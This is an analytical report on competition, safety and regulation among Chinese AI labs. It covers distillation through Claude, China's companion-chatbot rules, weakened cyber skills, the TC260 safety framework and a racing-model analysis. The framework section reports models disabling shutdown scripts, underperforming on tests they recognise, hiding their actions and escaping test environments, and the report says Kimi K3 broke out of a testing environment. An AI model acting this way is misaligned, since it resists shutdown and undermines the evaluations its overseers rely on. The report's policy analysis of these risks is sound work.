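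City subsidies do affect the registers. Qian warns that some companies may be filing models mainly to collect the money, while local governments cite the number of filings as proof of innovation. This weakens her case a little, since some of the private developers in the records may be there because a city paid them to file. But the subsidies strengthen her argument against a central plan, because a planner in Beijing would not want dozens of cities bidding against each other for the same firms. She also worries about waste, since many local governments are short of money.

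The central government sees local favouritism as part of the problem. According to HK01, officials have turned 19 general standards for local policies into a list of 66 banned practices, to stop governments from sheltering their own companies and splitting up the national market. The rewards add to the risk that local officials would go easy on their own labs if Beijing limited training, because a city that counts its models would not want to lose any.

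### Customers' questions sent to Claude

The best evidence that rivalry can push labs into conduct the state dislikes comes from September 2026. On 10 September, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models, in which it accused Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime of relaying requests to its Claude models to collect the answers for distillation. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) tallies about 190 million exchanges, including more than 151 million by Alibaba, about 23 million by Moonshot, and more than 12 million by DeepSeek in 14 days.

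Anthropic said some of these requests came from the labs' own customers, who did not know where their questions were going. It counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. In one case, according to 聯合新聞網, a user uploaded surveillance footage from around Chinese military bases and asked for an analysis of the people in it. The user thought Kimi was doing the analysis, but Claude did it. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of similarly sending Claude queries linked to a Russian defence ministry body, some of which contained working passwords for government databases.

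Such a relay would be commercially attractive because the lab gets real questions and a stronger model's answers to learn from, and the customer may get a better answer than the lab's own model could give. The Chinese government, which treats dependence on American technology as a danger, would strongly dislike it.

Within two weeks, the CAC sent officials to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot to interview executives and staff, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relied on people with knowledge of the matter. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* adds that Beijing feared military, police and company information had reached the United States, possibly in breach of China's data-security laws. Officials were weighing how serious the violations were and whether they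 were deliberate, and by 22 September they had not decided on a penalty.

These accounts all rest on The Information's story, and Anthropic competes with the labs it accused. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly. China's foreign ministry said it did not know the details and objected to distorted attacks on China, but Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, told its readers that using Anthropic amounted to handing data to America. The day after the news, Z.ai's shares fell by as much as 12% and MiniMax's by 6.8%. Parkiet's *Cios chińskich regulatorów w spółki AI* quoted a fund manager who said investors feared closer supervision could slow the development of Chinese models.

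If Anthropic's account is right, at least two labs took a legal and political risk that no official would have asked them to take, apparently to catch up faster. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese labs do as Beijing wishes. It also suggests that Beijing didn't know. Officials who test a chatbot before launch may be unable to tell which company's model wrote its answers, so they found out only when an American company reported it.

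The inquiry also suggests that the CAC cared much more about Chinese secrets leaving the country than about Chinese labs copying an American model. It summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on Moonshot and DeepSeek, even though Alibaba had apparently collected far more of Claude's answers than the two combined. Jing Yang, one of the reporters on The Information's story, attributed this focus to the examples in Anthropic's report. The inquiry does not seem to have deterred the state investors who joined DeepSeek's October funding round.

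### Whether the hurry has cost safety

People worried about racing fear that a lab will skip safety work to beat a rival. Most of the evidence of competition in China does not show whether labs do this. Lower token prices and free tea for users show how much a company wants customers. DeepSeek and Xiaomi cut their prices after making their models more efficient, and that efficiency work need not take time away from testing.

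Alibaba's response to Kimi K2 is more relevant because it came a week later, which left little time to test a model properly. But Alibaba may have had the update nearly ready, and an update aimed at coding scores might need less testing than a new model. The registers don't resolve this, because even in 2022 and 2023, when developers were supposed to file updates to their algorithms, only a few did.

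The alleged relaying of prompts is the clearest sign that competition makes Chinese labs careless. But the risk fell on customers and the Chinese state, and we can learn little from it about how the labs check for dangerous abilities. Better evidence would be a record of when a lab finished training a model, how long it planned to test it, and whether it shortened the tests after a rival's announcement. Testimony from the engineers involved would also help.

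Competition does not force every lab to release on time. DeepSeek reportedly delayed R2 in 2025, but investors were competing to fund the company a year later. A lab with that much support from investors could probably also withstand a delay for safety testing, if its managers thought the tests were worth it.

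## What Beijing has done to make labs hold back for safety

A lab's managers would find it easier to delay a model for safety if the government made their rivals wait too. Chinese officials have not done that for frontier models. They did set one industry-wide deadline in July 2026, for chatbots that act as friends or lovers, and several labs have since released models with weaker hacking skills. How much either episode shows about restraint depends on what the labs gave up, who required it, how much they lost by it, and whether it limited content, outflow or development.

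### Chatbots with personalities

The CAC, the NDRC and three other government bodies published the rules on humanlike AI on 10 April 2026 and gave companies until 15 July to comply, according to the American law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer "sustained emotional interaction". The exemptions include customer-service bots, workplace assistants and tools for education and research, as long as they do not involve that kind of interaction (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*).

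China's rules for humanlike AI services require providers to warn people against excessive use and step in when they detect addiction, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Providers also may not provoke extreme emotions in minors, encourage attachments that damage a user's real relationships, or train future models on sensitive conversations, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify and respond to dangers to users, and Article 19 requires them to make the service easy to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

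The companies behind the big apps responded by removing features. Tencent removed custom personas from Yuanbao in June. On 3 July ByteDance told users of Doubao that the app's agent feature would go offline on 15 July because of "product function adjustments". Doubao has more than 300 million monthly users. Alibaba said on 4 July that Qwen would disable humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. The most popular custom agents on Chinese chatbots included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols.

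The companies gave up more than the rules required. Qwen's notice also covered tutors and work assistants that users had built, which the rules exempt. Checking thousands of user-written personas would have been much more work than deleting the feature. The companies may also have welcomed a reason to drop it. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), internet commentator Liu Dingding said the platforms might want to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. ByteDance did not leave the business altogether, since Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app. The Decoder's headline therefore goes a little too far, because the government imposed duties and the companies decided that their main apps were better off without the feature.

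These are mostly limits on content, since they govern how a chatbot may talk to people and to whom. The ban on training with sensitive conversations does affect development, but it removes one source of data without limiting what a model may learn to do. The models behind the apps stayed as capable as before, and the disruption fell largely on users. Tencent's removal led to protests over lost chat histories, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026), and Doubao gave its users three months to save theirs.

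Even so, the rules bound every provider from the same day, as any limit on training would need to. ByteDance could not win over Alibaba's users by keeping what Alibaba had to drop. That probably made compliance easier, although the companies were giving up something they could do without. Officials had also narrowed the rules since the December 2025 draft, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*, a brief on a vendor's website. If so, the CAC again settled on a milder rule than it first proposed, as it had with generative AI in 2023.

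### Models with weaker hacking skills

The second episode concerns offensive cyber skills, which could do much more damage. In their November report for Bloomberg, Ding and Anderson found that recent Alibaba models and the Tencent and Moonshot models had weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Alibaba also withheld the weights of the latest version of its flagship Qwen model. Attackers like open weights because they can run the model on their own machines and change its settings. In October researchers at CrowdStrike, an American security company, said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

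Officials may have ordered the labs to do this, the labs may have been preparing for the export ban, or they may have had reasons of their own.

Ding and Anderson report what they call a series of signals from the government, but no order. The government could have issued an unpublished instruction, which a lab would have little to gain by disclosing. But labs all following the same instruction would be unlikely to behave as differently as these did. Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models, while Alibaba also withheld its weights. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after carrying out security reviews and alerting organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems.

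The timing of the cuts fits better with labs preparing for the export ban. The cuts followed MOFCOM's October draft, which would ban exports of AI attack tools and count new open-weight releases as exports. A lab that removed attack abilities from a model before release would have less to fear when the ban took effect. Labs also had time to prepare, because officials had consulted leading companies well before publishing the draft.

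This explanation has a problem. The draft exempted public technology, which gave labs a reason to release the more dangerous version before the rules were final, but Tencent and Moonshot seem to have done the opposite. They may have been less concerned with the draft's wording than with how officials would react if a model helped someone attack a power company while the ministry was still deciding how strict to be.

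The labs also had their own reasons to hold back, apart from government pressure. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who used to work at OpenAI, said in Hong Kong in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become capable of real harm. Moonshot had been embarrassed in August, when its model Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at the British government's AI Security Institute and researchers said the model lacked cybersecurity controls. American labs had been restricting their most cyber-capable models for months, so a Chinese lab could do the same without falling behind its American competitors' public products.

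Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights looks the most like ordinary business. Customers who cannot download a model have to pay Alibaba for access to it, and access through servers in China needs no export licence under the draft. That would have been reason enough to withhold the weights even without a safety concern. The export ban is the best single explanation for the reduced cyber abilities, though real worry among people like Yao probably contributed. An order from Beijing cannot be ruled out, but the known facts can be explained without one.

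The method determines whether the cuts limited development as well as outflow. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, recommends removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, which he calls a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though "not perfect". If a lab did this, its internal models would lack the skill too. If it instead trained a finished model to refuse cyberattack requests or forget the material, it could keep the original copy for itself. Neither Tencent nor Moonshot seems to have explained which method it used.

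It is hard to estimate how much the labs lose, but defenders may lose too, because a model that knows less about attacks may also be worse at investigating them. Hugging Face, the platform that hosts open models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

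### What officials have written about losing control

Neither episode dealt with the danger that worries Amodei most, an AI system that its makers can no longer control. Chinese officials have written about that danger every year since 2024 in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, publishes the framework under the CAC's guidance and has updated it each September.

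TC260 released the first version of its framework on 9 September 2024 and presented it as a way to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers, according to SESEC's English text, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The committee said it could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, released in 2025, TC260 added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first, and it adopted "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

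*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's international security centre (CISS), found no definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. It distinguished between a system ceasing to follow rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. The first can happen without the second, since a system may misbehave while its operators can still switch it off.

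Version 3.0 is much more concrete. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee wrote that AI was already showing signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction would outrun human foresight and control. It then described things that models had reportedly done:

- A model that had received an instruction to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task.
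- Models that recognised a test did worse on purpose, or hid what they had done, to get a better assessment.
- Models trying to raise their test scores escaped from isolated environments and broke into real systems outside.

TC260 concluded that models that deceive their testers could make safety evaluations unreliable and avoid human intervention. American labs say much the same about their own models. Regulators noticed this problem earlier than would be expected if Beijing acted only on visible threats to stability. It is unclear whether they will require anything of the labs before such a model does serious damage.

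In the same framework, TC260 called innovation and development the "first priority" and listed foreign export controls on chips and software among AI's safety risks. A Chinese official following the framework can therefore regard American limits on Nvidia's exports as the same category of danger as a hidden backdoor in a model.

Senior officials have also spoken about AI risks. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Wang's warning, unlike Chen's, would apply equally to a Chinese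 lab. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing- and Singapore-based research group Concordia AI, said that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

### What is binding

The framework does not oblige labs to do anything. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that it was a yardstick regulators could use when supervising companies, not a mandatory law, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He expected companies to follow it partly to earn customers' trust.

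Guidance can become a requirement in practice. A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews describes the framework shaping national standards, then industry rules, then how companies grade their own risks. The GB/T 45654 standard shows how this can work, since labs use it to prepare for registration although it is officially only a recommendation. But registration tests do not check for any of the three behaviours in TC260's list, so this part of the framework has not yet followed that path.

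The testing that regulators rely on also has gaps. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, said China still urgently needed routine professional tests for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said China had built an assessment system that combines companies' self-assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

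The table sets out how far each measure had come.

| Measure | Latest known stage | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike AI rules | In effect since 15 July 2026 | Binding | Public companion services |
| AI ethics review measures | Issued in March 2026 | Binding duty to review | AI work that carries ethical risks |
| Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Published in September 2026 | Advice | Development through to use |
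| Opinions on AI agents | Issued on 8 May 2026 | Policy document | Developers and users of agents |
| Standard on agent safety | Approved for drafting in July 2026 | Mandatory once adopted | Agents offered to the public |
| Industry ministry's safety benchmark | Seeking partners in July 2026 | Not yet built | Tests of generative AI models |
| Lifecycle safety standards and AI law | NDRC promised faster work in November 2026 | None yet | Intended to include development |

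None of these measures stops or caps a training run, or names a level of capability at which a lab must pause.

The ethics review measures are the rules that most directly affect a lab's internal work. Latham & Watkins writes that organisations whose AI activities may raise ethical risks must set up an ethics committee and review those activities, and that some high-risk work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs an outside expert review. People's Daily's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), which seems to describe the same text, says that ten government departments issued it on a trial basis and that reviews should consider controllability, training data selection and model design. So a Chinese lab already has some duty to examine a model before it has a product. However, the committee is part of the lab, so its members may feel pressure to approve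 work quickly when a rival is about to release something.

The opinions on agents are vaguer than they sound. Agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, such as booking a trip or repairing software. The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk, told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, and said users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. Lawyers writing for Mondaq note that the opinions are a policy document, but show where regulation is heading.

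The planned standard would have more force, since it is supposed to provide a legal basis for deciding which agents may enter the market. Xinhua reported in July that the national standards administration had approved work on it, with the CAC in charge and the state-owned carrier China Mobile among the lead drafters. The standard covers only agents that companies offer to the public, so a lab could still use an unsupervised agent to write code for its next model. The self-improvement that TC260 worries about would first happen in this kind of internal work.

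The industry ministry's benchmark may add little. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) in the South China Morning Post, it covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will check 31 risks in five categories, the same count as the registration standard, which suggests that the two share a list. If they do, the benchmark, like the standard, will leave out dangerous capabilities.

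### The NDRC's promise and the AI law

The most ambitious promises came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said the agency was speeding up legislation to cover AI throughout a model's life. He said officials would write safety standards and ethical guidelines for every stage, and developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report.

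Officials could learn of dangers that registration does not reveal if the disclosure duty covered incidents during training and testing. A lab would then have to report, for example, that a model had escaped from its test environment. If the duty covered only products on sale, officials would learn mainly about bugs. Wang does not appear to have said which he meant.

The report also says the new rules will extend control to data and computing power. Control over computing power could be used to limit training runs. But according to the report, the NDRC itself spoke of laws to support data, computing power and algorithms, which sounds more like help with building data centres. Wang also offered companies transition periods, test zones where they could make mistakes, and continued encouragement of open models until 2030.

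China has planned a general AI law for years. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, and the NDRC repeated the promise in its statement without giving a date. The law could make parts of the framework legally binding. It could equally focus on promoting the industry, with a safety chapter that leaves the details to the ministries.

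Binding rules affect what labs do. Sheehan noted that China's testing requirements delayed some model launches at first and pushed some companies out of generative AI, according to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line*. The industry withstood this, and Chinese institutions produced 35 notable models in 2025, against 59 from the United States, by the count of Stanford University's AI Index. The rules governed content, but they show that officials can impose a real delay on every lab without ruining the industry. That weakens the excuse that safety testing would be too expensive.

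### What the labs have promised and published

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a body with close ties to the industry ministry. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about risks. The commitments carry no penalties and set no level of capability at which a lab should stop.

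Zhipu had already gone further in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Along with companies such as OpenAI and Google, it promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. Foreign governments had asked for this commitment, which on paper limits what a Chinese lab can develop. The commitment is voluntary, and keeping it would put Zhipu at a disadvantage if its Chinese rivals did not do the same.

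Published tests for dangerous capabilities have come mainly from researchers outside the leading companies. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and American models for risks that included cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. It rated the results green, yellow or red. No model was rated red, but some reasoning models were rated yellow for deception or self-replication. Those models are now well behind the frontier, so the results are weak evidence about the risks of Kimi K3 or its successors. They do show that China has researchers who can run the tests that registration leaves out.

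The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI safety, compared eight companies in the AI Safety Index it published in December 2025. Its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and a panel of independent experts graded the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D-. The American companies xAI and Meta also received a D, so the main gap was between three American labs and the other five companies. No company scored above a D in existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling very powerful systems.

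These grades depend heavily on what a company publishes. The institute cautioned in an earlier edition that voluntary policies and public disclosure are less common among Chinese companies, which already answer to state regulators. A lab that tested its models carefully but reported the results only to the CAC would score badly. The low grades are therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot see what Chinese labs do about safety than that the labs do nothing.

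## Whether Beijing would slow its labs while the United States competes

Beijing has never ordered its frontier labs to slow down, so a forecast of whether it would has to start from what it stands to gain and lose. A government that can bind every lab in the country faces a different choice from a lab deciding alone.

Suppose China has five labs, and each one that pauses work on a dangerous kind of model reduces the expected harm to the country by 2 units. The five labs share that benefit equally, so each gets 0.4. A lab that pauses alone loses 3 units of business to its Chinese rivals and 1 unit to foreign ones. Each lab would lose 4 units to gain 0.4, so none of them pauses.

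Now suppose the government orders all five labs to pause on the same day. No Chinese lab can take customers from another, so each loses only the 1 unit that goes abroad. The country gives up 5 units and avoids 10 units of harm, so a government that counts the harm will give the order. If each lab would lose 3 units to foreign rivals, the country would give up 15 units to avoid 10, and the government would not give the order.

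The table adds two more invented cases.

| All five labs pause by order | Harm officials think they avoid | Business lost abroad | Worth ordering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loses 1 unit abroad | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Each loses 3 units abroad | 10 | 15 | No |
| Each loses 1 unit abroad, but officials believe only 40% of the warnings | 4 | 5 | No |
| Each would lose 3 units abroad, but American labs pause too | 10 | About 0 | Yes |

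The state's authority removes the largest loss a single lab would face by slowing down, the 3 units lost at home. It does not reduce foreign competition or make officials believe the warnings. It also works only if the labs expect officials to catch cheating, because a lab that secretly carried on could win customers from four rivals at once.

The example favors restraint by assuming that every Chinese pause makes China safer, whatever American labs do. If the worst danger to China comes from an American model, a Chinese pause achieves much less.

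### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the danger comes entirely from whoever finishes first. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

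A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all of them settle on the same level of safety. Suppose one team then trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it, because success has probability *s* either way and the team values its own success more than a rival's by *e*. Against this, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

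*e* × *s* / μ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If μ is at least *e* × *n*, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e* × *n*), which rises with each extra team.

To apply the formula to Beijing's choice, take a made-up case in which μ and *e* are both 1 and five Chinese labs race five American ones. With ten teams, the chance of disaster is 90%. If Beijing merges its five labs into one team, six teams remain and the chance falls only to 83%. If Washington does the same, two teams remain and it falls to 50%. If each team then minds the other's success half as much, so that *e* is 0.5, both take full precautions and the danger disappears. On these assumptions, one government acting alone achieves little, and less hostility between the two sides can matter as much as fewer competitors.

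In a second version of the model, where each team knows its own capability but not the others', adding teams lowers the danger if skill matters enough compared with risk-taking. Only weak teams cut corners in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

The model fits the Chinese labs imperfectly. In the model, a single winner takes the whole prize, whereas Moonshot and Alibaba sell one release after another and can lose a round without losing everything. A trailing team in the model also does no harm, however careless it is, because only the winner's AI counts. In reality, a trailing lab's AI can do damage, as the hackers who used DeepSeek's model showed. For a country that trails, the truth probably lies between the invented example and the model. A Chinese pause would make China somewhat safer, but by less than an American pause would.

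### How Beijing and its advisers answered the calls for pacing

Chinese officials had begun to set terms for AI talks with the United States before Amodei called for pacing, the proposal that labs deliberately slow the development of frontier AI. On 30 August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote that "substantive" talks could take place only after the United States proved that its own companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

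The official reaction to Amodei's essay of 12 September was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". An editorial in the state-owned China Daily called the push for a slowdown "self-serving" and compared the American labs' proposed coordination to a club that wrote its membership rules before its guest list, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. But the editorial also said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it welcomed the planned dialogue on AI safety.

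The most substantial Chinese objection is that the proposal contradicts itself. Telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang pointed out to the Global Times that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while seeking to widen the American lead, according to Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*. Amodei would answer that democracies need the lead in order to slow down safely. But in the invented example, he was asking Beijing to accept the foreign loss and help make it larger. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the same problem more politely to KPBS, asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts China's computing power.

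Beijing could not be sure that the American government wanted a slowdown either. On 14 September President Trump described the calls for his administration to step in as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Chinese officials therefore had an offer from companies that cannot bind their American rivals, and Trump, the one person who might have tried to bind them, had refused.

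Despite the hostility to the proposal, officials did not dismiss the danger. Premier Li Qiang had told a business conference in June that the risks of "losing control of technology" were growing, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. But Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, also quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), thought Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American firms because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

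Three senior Chinese experts gave more detail at a forum in Hong Kong in December. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had published new essays on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help.

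Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper relaying the South China Morning Post. He opposed holding back the whole industry over any single worry, but accepted limits on systems that could go beyond their design or rewrite their own goals.

Gong Ke, who runs an institute on China's AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development, and he distrusted powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

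Gong's two preferences conflict. In the invented example, market forces keep all five labs going when all five would be better off pausing. Aviation is also more strictly regulated than his remarks suggest. Regulators must approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and no Chinese body does anything similar for an AI model's dangerous abilities.

Beijing could gain from Gao's narrower limit even if it would lose from a full pause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a full pause avoids 2 units of harm per lab but each lab loses 3 units abroad. A ban on models that rewrite their own goals avoids 1.5 units of harm per lab, and each lab loses only 1 unit abroad. Across five labs, the country avoids 7.5 units of harm and loses 5, so the ban is worth ordering.

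Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when one of their models will cross the limits set for it. He thought recursive self-improvement had already begun and wanted better ways to monitor how models behave. If he is right, a rule that applies only to models that have already crossed a limit may come too late, which is the best argument for also limiting the speed of development. Gao and Gong did not answer this argument in the published accounts.

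None of the three can speak for the Party, and Gao runs a laboratory that a slowdown would affect. But Sheehan found that academics have considerable influence on Chinese AI rules, so their support for narrow limits and compulsory reporting is a reasonable guide to what officials might accept.

### How trailing affects the choice

The best American models were still ahead of the best Chinese ones in 2026. Qian writes that China is "always months behind" on benchmarks and nowhere close to catching up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score for general ability. Other measures make the gap look small, such as Abiri's figure of 2%, but that figure came from comparing test scores, and a small difference in scores can represent several months of work.

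Chinese lab leaders gave similar assessments in January. Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%, and thought even that optimistic. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said the gap "may be widening". They may have had a reason to sound gloomy, since one analyst suggested in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. But their assessments are consistent with the benchmarks.

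A pause is harder for China to accept while it trails, because each month of delay widens the gap. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this belief complicates any talks. After years of narrowing the gap, Beijing will not easily agree to stop just short of closing it. If officials think that AI will decide military power, they may put the foreign loss far above the 3 units in the example.

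Being behind the United States can also make restraint easier for China. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the leading country's models, so Beijing can watch what goes wrong at American labs and write rules before its own labs reach the same point. The standards committee TC260 seems to have done some of this when it listed models that escaped from their test environments.

A follower can also recover from a pause faster than a leader. Tencent's Yao Shunyu said in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) that once someone has proved a method works, Chinese teams are confident they can reproduce it, often within months. A Chinese lab that paused for half a year would probably need less than half a year to regain its position, if it had the chips.

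A joint slowdown would also benefit the trailing country by stopping the leader from pulling further ahead. That gives Beijing a reason to prefer a joint slowdown to a race it expects to lose. The reason weakens as Chinese labs catch up, and if one took the lead, Beijing would have the same excuse for delaying a slowdown that Washington has now.

One version of the racing model, in which every team knows every other team's capability, supports part of Amodei's case. The leading team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by enmity (*e*). When *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. A larger American lead would therefore make the race safer if American labs used it to take precautions.

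But in the model, the leader automatically uses its lead for safety, while real labs could use a longer lead to earn more or to move further ahead. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be large enough, so she expects the need to get further ahead to remain an argument against any limit. She thinks many of the fears behind that argument are misplaced, because China's electricity, data and engineers cannot make up for its shortage of advanced chips during a slowdown.

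### A slowdown imposed from abroad

In November 2026 the United States restricted remote access to advanced AI chips, which could slow Chinese labs without Beijing's agreement. Chinese companies had been renting time in foreign data centres on advanced American chips that they could not import. The Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale.

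The new rule took effect on 19 November. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres that share a job count as one. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the owner starts renting them out in this way.

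The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A lab running them at a third of that speed would need about two and a half years to match the largest Chinese training runs that Epoch AI has estimated. Without a licence, a lab can still rent enough chips to run a small model for customers abroad, but not enough to train a flagship model. Operators that already provide such rental services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, and officials will consider requests case by case.

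American labs had meanwhile got better at blocking distillation. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of these safeguards. The computing rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on a smaller existing model.

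Moonshot has more to lose from the rule because it rents its training computers and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months since July 2025. It expected that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the interval to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. It has looked for computers to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. One source said Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers became harder to collect.

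Reuters did not name its sources for these accounts, and neither lab commented. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Moonshot's forecast assumes that it loses all its overseas computing, which licences or new suppliers may prevent. GLM-5.5's missed date is firmer evidence than that forecast, but the explanation for the delay comes from one person.

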